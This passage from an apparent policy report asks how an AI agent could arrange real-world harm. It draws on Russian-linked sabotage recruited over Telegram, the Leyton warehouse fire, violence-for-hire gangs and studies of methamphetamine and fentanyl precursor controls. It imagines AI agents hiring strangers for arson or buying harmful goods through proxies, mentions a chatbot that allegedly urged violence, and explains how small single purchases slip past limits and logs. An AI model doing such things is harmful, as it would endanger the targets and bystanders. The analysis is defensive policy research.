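Legislators have started with suicide prevention. A California law that took effect in 2026, after Gavalas's death, requires chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, would let victims sue developers under product liability law. Such lawsuits may push companies to take more care, but because they come after the harm, they do not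 warn the people at risk.

Providers could be required to stop a conversation when their chatbot tells a user to commit violence at a real place, and to have an employee read it within a day and warn the police if the threat looks credible. This duty would be narrower and more workable than a general duty to report worrying users. Gavalas allegedly made his first trip on 29 September and his second on 1 October, so such a review could have happened between the two trips.

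## Strangers recruited online for sabotage in Europe

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, handlers on messaging apps have paid people across Europe to start fires, damage property and photograph sensitive sites. Many recruits never met the person who gave them the job, and some did not know whom they were working for. These cases are the closest known parallel to an AI agent hiring a stranger to do harm, but courts and police attribute them to human handlers.

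Western governments blame Russia for most of the campaign, and Moscow denies it. European countries have expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers since 2022. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that Russia now outsources much of those officers' work, often to people in personal difficulty or with criminal records.

### How many incidents

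Three public datasets give totals, and each has its own rule for what to include. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation, and the think tank GLOBSEC published one in *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026). The Associated Press (2025) built another from interviews with more than 40 European and NATO officials. The conflict-monitoring group ACLED published the third in *Testing the waters* (2025).

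| Dataset | Period | Incidents | Rule for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 | Researchers can confidently attribute the attack or plot to Russia |
| Associated Press | 2022 to December 2025 | 145 | Western officials link it to Russia, its proxies or Belarus |
| ACLED | January 2022 to April 2025 | 190 | At least one credible source reports suspicion of Russia |

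The totals overlap, so adding them together would count many incidents twice. ACLED's figure is the loosest because it includes 59 drone flights, which need no hired stranger, and leaves out events where Russia is clearly the perpetrator. Suspicion can also be wrong. European officials suspected Russia of blowing up the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, but later evidence pointed to a Ukrainian operation.

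The ICCT figure is the most useful because the ICCT also studied the people involved. It identified 172 perpetrators, about 95 per cent of whom had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. The ICCT figure is probably an undercount, since German authorities alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, though they rarely identify who was responsible.

The Associated Press counted one arson or explosives plot in 2023, 26 in 2024 and six in 2025. Some officials believe that Russia paused the campaign around the start of 2025 to please the new US administration. Part of the apparent fall may instead reflect delays in attribution, because investigators can take months to establish a link to Moscow. ICCT's latest update added 20 incidents from 2024 that its first report had missed.

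### The market in hired violence

Criminal gangs recruit in much the same way. Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses the term "violence as a service" for threats, assaults and killings that people carry out for a fee, often on instructions they receive online. Riehle (2025), in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*, notes that many recruits are young. The Norwegian police report in *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (Politiet, 2025) that the gangs choose young people to reduce their own risk, and attract them with money, status or a sense of belonging.

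In April 2025, Europol and several national police forces set up a task force called GRIMM to pursue these networks. Euronews (2026) reported that the task force identified more than 1,400 people in its first year, and the Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026) reported that its work led to 280 arrests. These are counts of people, not attacks, so they do not show how common hired violence is or how much of it police prevent.

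Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025) divides the first 193 people arrested into 84 recruiters, 63 alleged perpetrators, 40 people who provided other help and six instigators. Police can evidently find recruiters, but only about 3 per cent of those arrested had allegedly ordered the violence.

### The Leyton warehouse fire

On the night of 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, used by businesses that sent humanitarian aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage and endangered people in nearby flats, but nobody was hurt. The sentencing remarks in the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) describe how the job passed from the client to the men at the scene.

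The client was the Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation that the Russian leadership had brought under its direct control in 2023. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicester, joined a Wagner channel on the messaging app Telegram and was soon in touch with two accounts, one of them called Privet Bot. The judge treated the accounts as anonymous recruiters acting as proxies for Wagner, despite the word "Bot" in one of the names.

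Earl never went to the warehouse. He offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact, who passed it to a friend from college. The friend brought in two more men, one of whom found a driver through his mother. A jury acquitted the driver of knowing involvement.

| Person | How he joined | What he knew before the fire | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Contacted Wagner himself | The client and the link to Ukraine | 17 years in custody, 6 on licence |
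| Jake Reeves | Through Earl | That it was arson, but not for whom | 12 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Nii Mensah | Through Reeves | The same | 9 years in custody, 1 on licence |
| Jakeem Rose | Through Mensah | The same | 8 years 10 months in custody, 1 year on licence |
| Ugnius Asmena | Through Mensah | The same | 7 years in custody, 1 on licence |

The sentences for Earl and Reeves also cover a later plot against a Russian dissident in London. Earl's includes two years for drug dealing, and Rose's includes ten months for carrying a knife.

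Reeves told a probation officer that someone online had described the target as a "bad person" and promised him £8,000. Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000. Earl was due only £9,000, according to the BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London*. If these accounts are right, the men further down the chain expected far more than the client had agreed to pay. Wagner then found fault with the work and withheld part of the fee, and Earl said he received €5,000.

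ICCT classes Earl as a "believer" who acted out of conviction. But the judge, who had seen his messages, thought his support for Russia might have been role play and found that his main motive was greed. His motive matters for the comparison with AI because an agent could more easily offer a recruit money than a cause to believe in.

The case began as an ordinary local investigation. A senior officer told the Associated Press that a trainee detective noticed that the business belonged to Ukrainians and held communications equipment used by the military. Inside Croydon (2025) reports that local officers also learned of a connection to another warehouse with the same Ukrainian owner. Cameras had recorded the men at the scene. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and found evidence of the wider plans on his phone. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, Earl and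 Reeves were the first people convicted under the National Security Act 2023 for activity linked to a foreign state.

### Ignorance of the client was no defence

The men at the warehouse knew they were committing arson, so they were not innocent agents in the legal sense, but they did not know why they had been asked to do it. Their lawyers argued that a court should not treat the crime as connected to terrorism for anyone who was unaware of its purpose. The judge disagreed and compared them to a burglar who steals a locked case without asking what is inside. If the case holds medicine for a gravely ill patient, the crime is worse, even if the burglar did not know. She did reduce the effect of the terrorism connection on their sentences to reflect what they had not known.

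This reasoning depends on the motive of whoever commissioned the fire. If an AI agent had ordered it without its user's knowledge, a court might struggle to find any terrorist purpose, though the arsonists would still be guilty of arson.

### A client nobody identified

In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian living in London, set fire to a car and the entrances of two homes connected with Keir Starmer, then the Prime Minister. He took orders from a Telegram contact he knew as "EL", for whom he had already done smaller jobs. He neither knew nor cared who owned the property, according to the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026). He was short of food at times and wanted money for his father's medical treatment. The judge sentenced him to seven years in prison and sentenced a friend who had helped organise the jobs to two years.

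Prosecutors described EL as a Russian speaker, but the Associated Press reports that nobody established the person's identity. The judge made no finding that Russia was responsible and said only that Lavrynovych had served an unknown cause. The case therefore does not belong in a count of attributed Russian attacks, but it shows that a recruit will commit a serious crime for a client he knows almost nothing about. Lavrynovych's experience would probably have been much the same if EL had been software.

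One man did walk away from the car fire. Lavrynovych had brought him as a helper without telling him the plan, and when the man realised what was happening, he put down the phone he was supposed to film with and ran. EL was unhappy with the footage and paid nothing, but the car had already burned, and Lavrynovych attacked the two homes within the next five days. The helper's refusal left the client with less proof of the attack, but only a prompt report to the police could have prevented the later fires.

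### Most of the acts needed nothing controlled

None of the datasets separates controlled goods from ordinary ones, so the public figures give only a rough upper limit on the share of cases where controls on explosives could have mattered. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, found in *Russia’s Shadow War Against the West* that 35 per cent of the attacks in its database involved explosives or incendiaries. Daly's *Russia’s criminal army strikes Europe from within in a wave of attacks* reports that arson and explosives together made up about a quarter of the first ICCT and GLOBSEC count. The Associated Press figures for 2023 to 2025 are similar, with 33 such plots among 145 incidents.

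All three figures combine explosives with arson, which can be committed with goods on general sale. Both London cases used only such goods. The share that depended on controlled explosives or their ingredients is therefore probably well below a third. A few other plots, such as planned assassinations, may have needed firearms, but the figures do not separate these either. ACLED lists 37 cases of spying, vandalism and parcels of animal remains, for which no seller would have had reason to refuse a sale.

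Controls may still make an attack less deadly. When planning the attack on the dissident's businesses, Earl first discussed an explosion, then agreed to a fire when an associate asked whether one would do. The judge thought a fire would have endangered lives but explosives would have been worse. This kind of displacement is helpful, though people in the flats above would still have been at risk.

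Russia can also supply its recruits with explosives, so they don't need to buy them. In one 2024 plot, a man working for Russian military intelligence collected explosives from a hidden store in Lithuania. Sales rules cannot stop this kind of supply. An AI agent without state backing would have no such store, so controls on explosives and their ingredients should hinder it more than they have hindered Russia.

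### Where plots failed

Of the 110 incidents in the first ICCT and GLOBSEC report, 89 went ahead and the authorities foiled 21, according to Hvylya's *110 sabotage acts in three years*. The real proportion of foiled plots is probably higher, because security services do not publicise every plot they stop.

Most of the publicly known successes came from police and intelligence work. Earl's arrest ended the plot against the dissident after he had chosen targets and arranged reconnaissance. In October 2025 Polish and Romanian authorities stopped a plan to send incendiary parcels through a Ukrainian courier company. Investigating one attack often prevents the next, especially when handlers reuse the same people. In the Starmer case, detectives used camera footage to find Lavrynovych and arrested him the day after the last fire, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Two men sentenced for conspiracy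 to commit arson*.

Cooperation between countries is a weak point. Polish officials blame a November 2025 railway attack on a man whom a Ukrainian court had already convicted of sabotage in his absence. Poland's interior minister said the man was able to enter Poland because Ukraine had not told Polish officials about the conviction. Such gaps can matter a great deal, because about half of the perpetrators in the ICCT data had travelled to the target country for the job.

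Recruits also botch plans. Two men who travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn military equipment failed to set it alight, and a man in a hotel near Paris accidentally set off his own explosives. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called criminals recruited for cash unreliable and not very professional. But their incompetence is a poor safeguard, because amateurs are also more likely to hurt bystanders or themselves.

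Telegram could have acted against the recruitment before the Leyton fire. In 2023 and 2024, a pro-Wagner channel with more than 500,000 subscribers published at least eight advertisements asking people in Europe to contact Privet Bot. These advertisements were public, unlike the app's private chats, which can be encrypted so that the company cannot read them. The court record does not mention Telegram trying to remove them. Europol wants technology companies to help detect and block recruitment, according to TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*, and public advertisements are the obvious place to start.

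Payment firms have had less opportunity to prevent attacks. In both London cases the client paid, or refused to pay, after seeing proof of the fire, so freezing the transfer would not have prevented it. The recruits were also willing to continue without being paid for earlier jobs. Lavrynovych agreed to burn the houses after getting nothing for the car, and Reeves and Mensah discussed another job while still chasing payment for Leyton. Payment records can help investigators identify a client, but an expert on illicit finance observes in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that money moves quickly through cryptocurrency and informal cash services, while legal cooperation across borders is slow.

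The public record rarely shows sellers or carriers stopping a plot. In July 2024, parcels caught fire at warehouses in Germany, Poland and Britain, and the authorities foiled a fourth attempt. No published account of these cases describes a shop assistant refusing a sale. This is to be expected when the goods are ordinary, though a refused sale that ended a plot early might never be reported.

People who knew about the plans had the best chance to stop them. Ashton Evans, who bought drugs from Earl, had part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire and later discussed joining the attack on the dissident's businesses, but he told nobody. The judge gave him six years in custody for failing to disclose information about terrorism, on top of a sentence for drug dealing. A legal duty to report can encourage people like Evans to come forward.

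### What an AI agent could copy

To direct Lavrynovych, EL had to send an address, ask for a video and promise money, all of which an AI agent can do. An agent could also talk to many candidates at once and would lose little if police arrested one of them. A human client who used an agent to recruit could more easily deny involvement, because the agent could not identify the client in court, although investigators might be able to do so from its logs.

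An AI agent cannot meet recruits in person, but it could recruit one person and rely on that person to find others. ICCT found that roughly 90 per cent of perpetrators acted with at least one other person, and friends often did the recruiting. At Leyton, the client needed to reach only Earl, and each recruit then found the next through people he knew. An agent would have more trouble using recruiters who depend on personal history, such as contacts from prison or acquaintances from occupied parts of Ukraine.

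Most recruits who travelled for a job received only a few hundred euros, which a private user's agent could afford, so Russia's larger budget matters less than its size suggests. A more important difference is that Russia can benefit even when a job fails, because a botched fire still causes alarm and uses up police time. An agent trying to injure a particular person gains nothing from a botched attempt, so it would need more reliable helpers than many of those Russia has hired.

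Human judgement gave the handlers only limited control. Wagner's contacts recognised that some of Earl's boasts were false, and after he carried out the Leyton attack early and without permission, they told him to get approval before the next fire. CSIS describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the person who does the work has different goals from the person who pays for it. An AI agent would face the same problem, and there is no public evidence on whether it would manage criminal recruits better or worse than a human handler.

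The biggest difference may be how much attention these cases receive. The head of one large European intelligence service told the Associated Press that Russian interference takes up as much of the agency's time as terrorism. British police now train front-line officers to recognise possible state-backed incidents. An arson arranged by an AI agent over a private grudge would have no foreign connection to alert them, and it might stay with a local team that has never had to ask an AI company for its records. Police could make that request routine whenever an arrested suspect says the orders came from a stranger online.

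## Controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine and fentanyl

Most of the saboteurs in Europe used goods that anyone can buy without question, so their cases provide little evidence of how well controls on goods work. Controls on drug ingredients provide much more. The United States has regulated the precursors of methamphetamine since 1988 and has tightened the rules several times. Researchers can also track the drug market month by month, because undercover officers record the price and purity of what they buy, hospitals and employers test people for drugs, and police log the laboratories they find. Precursor controls therefore probably have the longest measured record of any kind of diversion control.

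Most of that record concerns producers who need a steady supply. A person running an errand for an AI agent might need to buy only once, so some of the findings apply to that case much better than others.

### The 1995 action against suppliers

In mid-1995 the US government acted against suppliers of methamphetamine precursors and caused a sudden shortage. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the market and its harms before and after. Many measures changed abruptly at the same time, which gradual changes in demand or policing could not easily explain.

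| Measure | Change after the action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50 per cent | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35 per cent | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
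| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50 per cent | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 per cent. There was no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

The action affected the whole country at once, so no untouched state could serve as a comparison. The recovery is therefore harder to interpret than the initial fall, because other changes in the market or in drug policy could have affected it. But the fall was so large and sudden that it is hard to attribute to anything else, and the control on ingredients kept many people out of hospital for about a year.

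Dobkin and Nicosia thought the action worked because a few suppliers dominated the market. Methamphetamine precursors come from a complex industrial process that small producers cannot copy, so removing a few suppliers left a large gap in supply. They doubted that the same approach would work as well for cocaine or heroin, whose sources are less centralised.

### Limits and logbooks at the pharmacy counter

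Each new federal law pushed producers towards sources that were still unregulated. By the early 2000s, many small laboratories were using cold medicines from ordinary shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states responded by limiting how much of these medicines one customer could buy and requiring shops to keep them behind the counter or in locked cabinets. Most also required identification, and 24 made shops keep a log of buyers. A federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006.

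Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, had a better comparison than the 1995 action had allowed, because states acted in different months. They could compare a state that had just restricted sales with states that had not yet done so. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected every state equally. In its simplest form, their model was:

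Y(s,t) = β × Law(s,t) + α(s) + γ(t) + ε(s,t)

Y is the outcome in state s and month t, such as the number of laboratories that police found. Law is 0 before the restrictions and 1 afterwards, and β is the effect of the law. The term α(s) covers lasting differences between states, γ(t) covers whatever changed nationwide in that month, and ε is the remaining error.

The researchers estimated about five fewer laboratory discoveries a month in an average state, a 36 per cent drop from about 14. If anything, this understates the effect, because some police forces visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks and so may have found a larger share of the remaining laboratories. If the true number halved while each laboratory became 10 per cent more likely to be found, discoveries would fall by only 45 per cent.

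Methamphetamine use did not fall when the number of laboratories did. The price hardly moved, and purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. The estimated effect on positive drug tests at work was almost zero, and precise enough to rule out a change of more than a tenth. Hospital tests and drug arrests showed no clear change either. National pharmacy chains adopted the restrictions everywhere in mid-2005, which could have hidden an effect, but the researchers found the same pattern in the 22 states that had acted before then.

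The likely explanation is that the laboratories supplied too little of the market. The researchers estimate that the laws cut production capacity within a state by about a quarter. They cite a US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimate that domestic laboratories, excluding the largest, supplied only 35 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. A quarter of 35 per cent is less than a tenth of the total, and producers in Mexico could replace that amount.

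The laws still did some good, because methamphetamine laboratories can explode and they contaminate homes where children live. But the laws mainly helped people near the laboratories, while they inconvenienced everyone with a cold.

### Electronic purchase logs

Shops using paper logbooks cannot see what a customer bought elsewhere, so several states linked the logs electronically in a system that could block sales once a customer reached the limit. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a review by the US Congress's audit office, compared laboratory incidents in the three states that had used such systems longest. An incident can be a working laboratory, a dump site or a find of chemicals or equipment.

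| State | Electronic log began | Incidents in 2004 | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

Incidents fell until 2007, after the sales restrictions, then rose despite the electronic logs. GAO attributed the rise partly to new production methods and partly to producers recruiting others, including students, elderly people and homeless people, to buy for them. These three states had no matched comparison group, so it is unclear whether incidents would have risen even faster without the logs. Even so, a system is a weak defence against a determined organiser if many recruits can defeat it by each making a lawful purchase.

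The logs worked better as evidence. Investigators used them to estimate how much medicine a suspect had diverted and to choose which shops to ask for video footage. But officers in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that blocking sales automatically had made their work harder. Their older systems let a customer exceed the limit and then alerted the police, who could use the violation to get a warrant. Under the new system, nobody exceeded the limit, so suspects no longer stood out.

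Whether a system should refuse a suspicious sale or allow it and report it depends on the danger. If a single sale could contribute to a death, the system should refuse it, even if the police lose a lead. If harm requires many purchases over months, allowing and reporting the sale may prevent more harm. A system could also refuse the sale and report the attempt, but this would flag many people who had simply lost count of their purchases.

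### Prescription-only rules

Oregon went further in July 2006 by requiring a prescription for the cold medicines, and Mississippi did the same in July 2010. Under these rules, a recruit could no longer buy them at a local shop without a doctor's approval.

GAO's statistical model associated Oregon's prescription requirement with a fall of more than 90 per cent in the rate of laboratory incidents. That figure probably overstates the rule's effect. Incidents in Oregon had already dropped by nearly 63 per cent between 2004 and 2005, and from 2005 to 2011 they fell by 76 to 94 per cent in neighbouring states that required no prescription. *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only* (Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues, 2012) found no significant effect in Oregon. So few laboratories remained there by mid-2006 that no rule could have reduced their number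 much further.

The evidence from Mississippi is stronger because laboratories were still common there. The same researchers found that the rule cut laboratory discoveries by about half, with no comparable fall in nearby states. GAO found large falls in most of Mississippi's neighbours by the end of 2011, but those may partly reflect missing reports. Local police had a reason to report laboratories because the DEA paid to clean them up, but that funding lapsed from February to October that year. The researchers' data ended in early 2011, so the lapse would have had little effect on their result.

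In *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) compared Mississippi over two years with a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted average of other places that had matched the real state before the law. Police found 766 small laboratories in the real Mississippi, 77 per cent fewer than the 3,403 in the synthetic one. The researchers repeated the exercise for every other state except Oregon, as if each had passed the law, and none showed as large an effect. The match is imperfect because more than a quarter of the synthetic state is the District of Columbia, a city that has little in common with Mississippi. But two different methods found a large drop, so the rule very probably worked against small laboratories.

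It did not make methamphetamine scarcer. The Mississippi study found no effect on price, and Oregon officials reported that the drug was still widely available because traffickers brought it in from elsewhere. Some people also crossed into states with looser rules to buy the medicines.

The public benefits were mostly local. In Mississippi, the number of children officials classed as endangered by drugs fell by 81 per cent in the first year. Oregon's bill for cleaning up laboratories fell from about $580,000 in 2005 to $43,000 in 2011, although part of that saving would have happened anyway. GAO found no large increase in work for doctors and pharmacists, but it lacked the data to estimate the cost to patients.

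Both states later dropped their prescription rules. Citeline's *Pseudoephedrine Tide Turns* reports that Mississippi returned to sales without a prescription and required shops to use an electronic log instead. Oregon repealed its rule in 2021, according to CHPA (2021), a trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines that had campaigned for the change. Manufacturers also paid for the electronic system that GAO reviewed, so the industry was funding the main alternative to a rule that reduced its sales. Still, patients could fairly complain that they bore the burden of a rule that protected some neighbourhoods without reducing drug use.

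Despite controls at American pharmacies, the purity-adjusted price of methamphetamine fell by 57 per cent between 2007 and 2015, and purity rose from 56 to 92 per cent, according to DEA data in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*. Domestic production was shrinking for much of that time, but the controls had shifted supply to Mexico, which had become the main source.

### The argument for a fentanyl shortage

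Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain. Most of the illegal supply in the United States comes from Mexican criminal groups, which make it with chemicals from China. Deaths rose for 15 years and then began to fall in mid-2023. Liu (2026) gives the official figures in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

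| Year | All US overdose deaths | Deaths involving fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 105,007 | 72,776 |
| 2024 | 79,384 | 47,735 |
| 2025 (provisional estimate) | 69,973 | 38,084 |

In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, January 2026), Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argue that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade explains much of the fall in deaths. They calculate that the annual rate of fentanyl deaths dropped by more than a third between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. Because traffickers don't publish supply data, the researchers had to infer the shortage from several indirect signs.

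One sign is the fall in the purity of fentanyl powder. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, a later paper that tests the argument, summarises their figures, which show purity falling from around 25 per cent in the spring or early summer of 2023 to 11 per cent at the end of 2024. A weaker dose is less likely to kill, so this would reduce deaths even if people bought the drug as often as before. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* adds some support from a different kind of data, reporting lower levels of fentanyl in people starting treatment.

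Users also complained of shortages, and the researchers found a surge in Reddit discussion of a fentanyl "drought". Seizures fell too, although that could also happen if police looked for the drug less.

Overdose deaths in Canada fell at about the same time as those in the United States. Canada has very different drug policies and makes much of its own fentanyl, but it gets precursors from China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*. A change in American policing or treatment could not easily have caused the fall in Canada, but a shortage of shared ingredients could have. Driscoll (2026), in *Study*, a summary from the lead author's university, quotes co-author Jonathan Caulkins as saying that the two countries' epidemics had also grown in parallel.

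### Doubts about the shortage

Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that weaker drugs are not the same as fewer drugs, since dealers could be selling as many bags as ever with less fentanyl in each. This matters for describing the market, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about deaths, because one would expect dealers who are short of fentanyl to dilute it. Filter's stronger objection is that the people who post about fentanyl on Reddit do not represent everyone who uses it, as the researchers acknowledge.

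The decline also began at different times in different states. In some, the overdose death rate peaked as early as 2021 and then fell gradually, according to *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. A shortage that began in 2023 cannot explain a fall that had already started. The same paper reports a correlation of only 0.37 between purity and deaths from January 2019 to October 2024, which means that purity accounts for roughly 14 per cent (0.37 squared) of the variation in deaths. That does not rule out a strong effect in 2023 and 2024, but it suggests that other factors mattered a great deal in the earlier years.

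Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal have a rival explanation for the fall in overdose deaths, according to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argue that Covid pushed deaths above their long-term trend by disrupting treatment, jobs and incomes, so deaths would fall as life returned to normal. They also suggest that so many of the most vulnerable users died during the pandemic that fewer people remained at high risk. They accept that a shortage may also have contributed.

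Their explanation weakens the Canadian comparison, because Canada went through the pandemic too. It accounts less well for the drop in purity, which a return to normal life would not obviously cause. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, draws parallels between the decline in overdose deaths and the decline in US homicides. If the two share a cause, it probably isn't a shortage of chemicals.

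Wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, almost certainly also saved lives. Judging by the purity figures, supply was probably disrupted in some way, but nobody has shown how much of the fall in deaths this explains.

### Did Chinese controls cause it?

A shortage would not prove that precursor controls worked. Vangelov and colleagues write only that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", but Driscoll's summary gives Chinese restrictions on precursors as the most likely reason fentanyl became less available.

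The timing fits that claim poorly, because deaths had begun to fall months before the United States and China agreed on a crackdown around a summit in November 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that China then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict roughly 55 more substances. Keith Humphreys, a co-author, suggests that China may have started acting before the announcement. This is possible, but showing it would require evidence of arrests, closures or blocked shipments in the first half of 2023.

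China placed seven more substances under control in September 2024 and two more in July 2025. Those controls came too late to have started the decline, though they might have helped to prolong it.

Liu told Congress that a supply shock was "a plausible explanation, not a settled causal finding". She recommends judging China's cooperation by export licences refused, shipments seized, prosecutions, company closures and blocked payments, but finds little public evidence of sustained results on any of these. There are individual successes. In 2024, for example, Chinese authorities told the US Justice Department that they had made arrests and dissolved a company that American prosecutors had indicted, but closing one company is too little to explain tens of thousands fewer deaths.

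Liu is right to be cautious. Changes inside the Mexican cartels could also have reduced supply without any action by Beijing. The fentanyl case is therefore weaker evidence for precursor controls than the 1995 action, when the market was disrupted immediately after the government intervened.

Methamphetamine purity and hospital admissions had largely returned to their earlier levels within 18 months, but provisional figures show fentanyl deaths still falling two and a half years after they began to decline. If a shortage of precursors did start this decline, either the shortage has lasted unusually long or something else is now reducing deaths.

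### Displacement to uncontrolled chemicals

Traffickers can use a list of controlled precursors to see which chemicals to avoid, just as legitimate companies use it to see which to watch. When a government adds a chemical, producers can look for one that is not yet listed, find suppliers in another country, or make a different drug. The Cato Institute commentary predicts all three for fentanyl and compares the policy to a game of whack-a-mole.

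In 2019 China banned fentanyl-related substances as a class defined by chemical structure, so traffickers could no longer evade the law by slightly changing the molecule. According to Liu, the Chinese part of the trade then moved from finished fentanyl to its ingredients. China began controlling more of those ingredients, and in November 2025 it started requiring licences to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. In May 2026 it raised the number to 16 and warned companies about eight others that people could use to make synthetic drugs.

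Class-wide rules are harder to apply to ingredients than to finished drugs. Few people have a lawful reason to buy a new variant of fentanyl, but factories use many chemicals related to the ingredients to make medicines, pesticides and plastics, and a broad ban would affect all of these uses. Warnings can work faster because honest companies can act on them before the law changes, though dishonest companies can ignore them.

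Europe faces the same problem. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed reforming the European Union's drug-precursor rules and published an impact assessment. The EU also brought nine more substances under control in 2026. These additions close known gaps, but nine in one year are also a sign that the list needs frequent updating. If each addition takes many months, producers will usually switch to uncontrolled substances before the list is updated.

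Listing chemicals more quickly would help, and so would duties that apply whether or not a chemical is listed. A supplier that knows its customers can question an order for an unlisted chemical from a company with no apparent use for it. The EU already requires sellers of explosives precursors to report suspicious transactions. Such reporting depends on sellers knowing what to look for, and it does little to stop a supplier who is part of the scheme.

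Displacement can also bring new harms. Peter Reuter, who co-wrote the fentanyl study, told Filter that methamphetamine use rose after a heroin shortage in Australia in 2000, though he was confident that the shortage brought substantial benefits overall. Controls on ingredients might favour large criminal groups, which can probably replace a lost supplier more easily than small producers can.

Even so, traffickers lose time and money when they have to change ingredients, and the delay may save lives. The 1995 shortage halved hospital admissions for a time, though the market recovered. Kasey Vangelov, lead author of the fentanyl study, says of fentanyl's decline that tens of thousands of people are alive because of the disruption, even if producers find new precursors outside China. Even if her explanation of the cause is wrong, a temporary fall in deaths is worth having.

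### Bulk supply and single purchases

All of these policies aim to restrict supplies to a continuing trade. Traffickers need ingredients month after month, so a government can disrupt the trade substantially by closing a supplier or delaying shipments, without stopping every order. An AI agent trying to injure one person poses a different problem, because a single small purchase might be enough.

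When methamphetamine tripled in price, people who bought it every week had to cut back, but a buyer who needs something only once can pay three times as much. Shortages also affect a whole market, but the few packets left on a shelf may be enough for one harmful act.

The standard of success also changes. Removing 36 per cent of laboratories is a substantial achievement, but if a check stopped the same share of attempted poisonings, most attempts would still get past it, though it would be worth having. Its effect would not show up in average prices or purity, and there would be too few cases for a study like Dobkin and colleagues'.

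Controls that look for patterns lose most of their value against a single small purchase. A purchase limit has no effect on a customer who stays below it, and an electronic log shows only one ordinary sale. Financial monitoring is also better suited to larger sums. Liu reports that US financial institutions filed 1,246 reports of suspected fentanyl-related activity in 2024, covering about $1.4 billion. Those reports average more than $1 million each, while an agent might pay someone $30 to visit a pharmacy. Distributors of prescription opioids likewise find it easier to spot a pharmacy that orders far too much than one patient who misuses a single packet.

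Proxy purchases would also be easier for an agent to arrange. Methamphetamine producers had to find many helpers and keep going back to them, which gave police more people to question. An agent might need only one, whom it could hire through a site like RentAHuman.

In other ways the agent would be worse off than a drug trafficker. Trafficking groups have stockpiles, experienced chemists and a steady income to pay for new suppliers. They also had years to adapt to American precursor laws. An agent working for one angry user has none of this, so a seller's refusal might end the plan. But the agent might also just hire somebody else, because another attempt would take little effort. The evidence from drug controls doesn't show which is more likely, since it tracks markets and not individual plans.

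The effect on small laboratories is probably the best guide in that record. Their operators often relied on ordinary shops and had few alternatives, so they resembled a lone plotter more than the cartels did. Electronic logs did not stop these laboratories, but Mississippi's prescription rule apparently removed most of them. A hired stranger cannot easily get a prescription without a medical reason.

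A pharmacist's judgement can serve the same purpose with less burden on patients. In 2011 Arkansas began requiring pharmacists to decide whether a customer without a prescription had a legitimate medical need for these cold medicines. GAO reports that Walmart and other retailers instead chose to require a prescription from everyone. A large chain may prefer a fixed rule to thousands of individual decisions that its staff would have to defend. Lawmakers who want sellers to use their judgement may need to protect those who make honest mistakes.

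The right control therefore depends on how much of the product a person needs to do serious harm. If one packet is enough, someone has to check each buyer before the sale, most reliably by requiring a prescription or licence. If the harm requires many packets, purchase limits are more useful than the methamphetamine record suggests, because they would force an AI agent to recruit more people, any of whom might become suspicious and call the police.

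## The European Union's rules on explosives precursors

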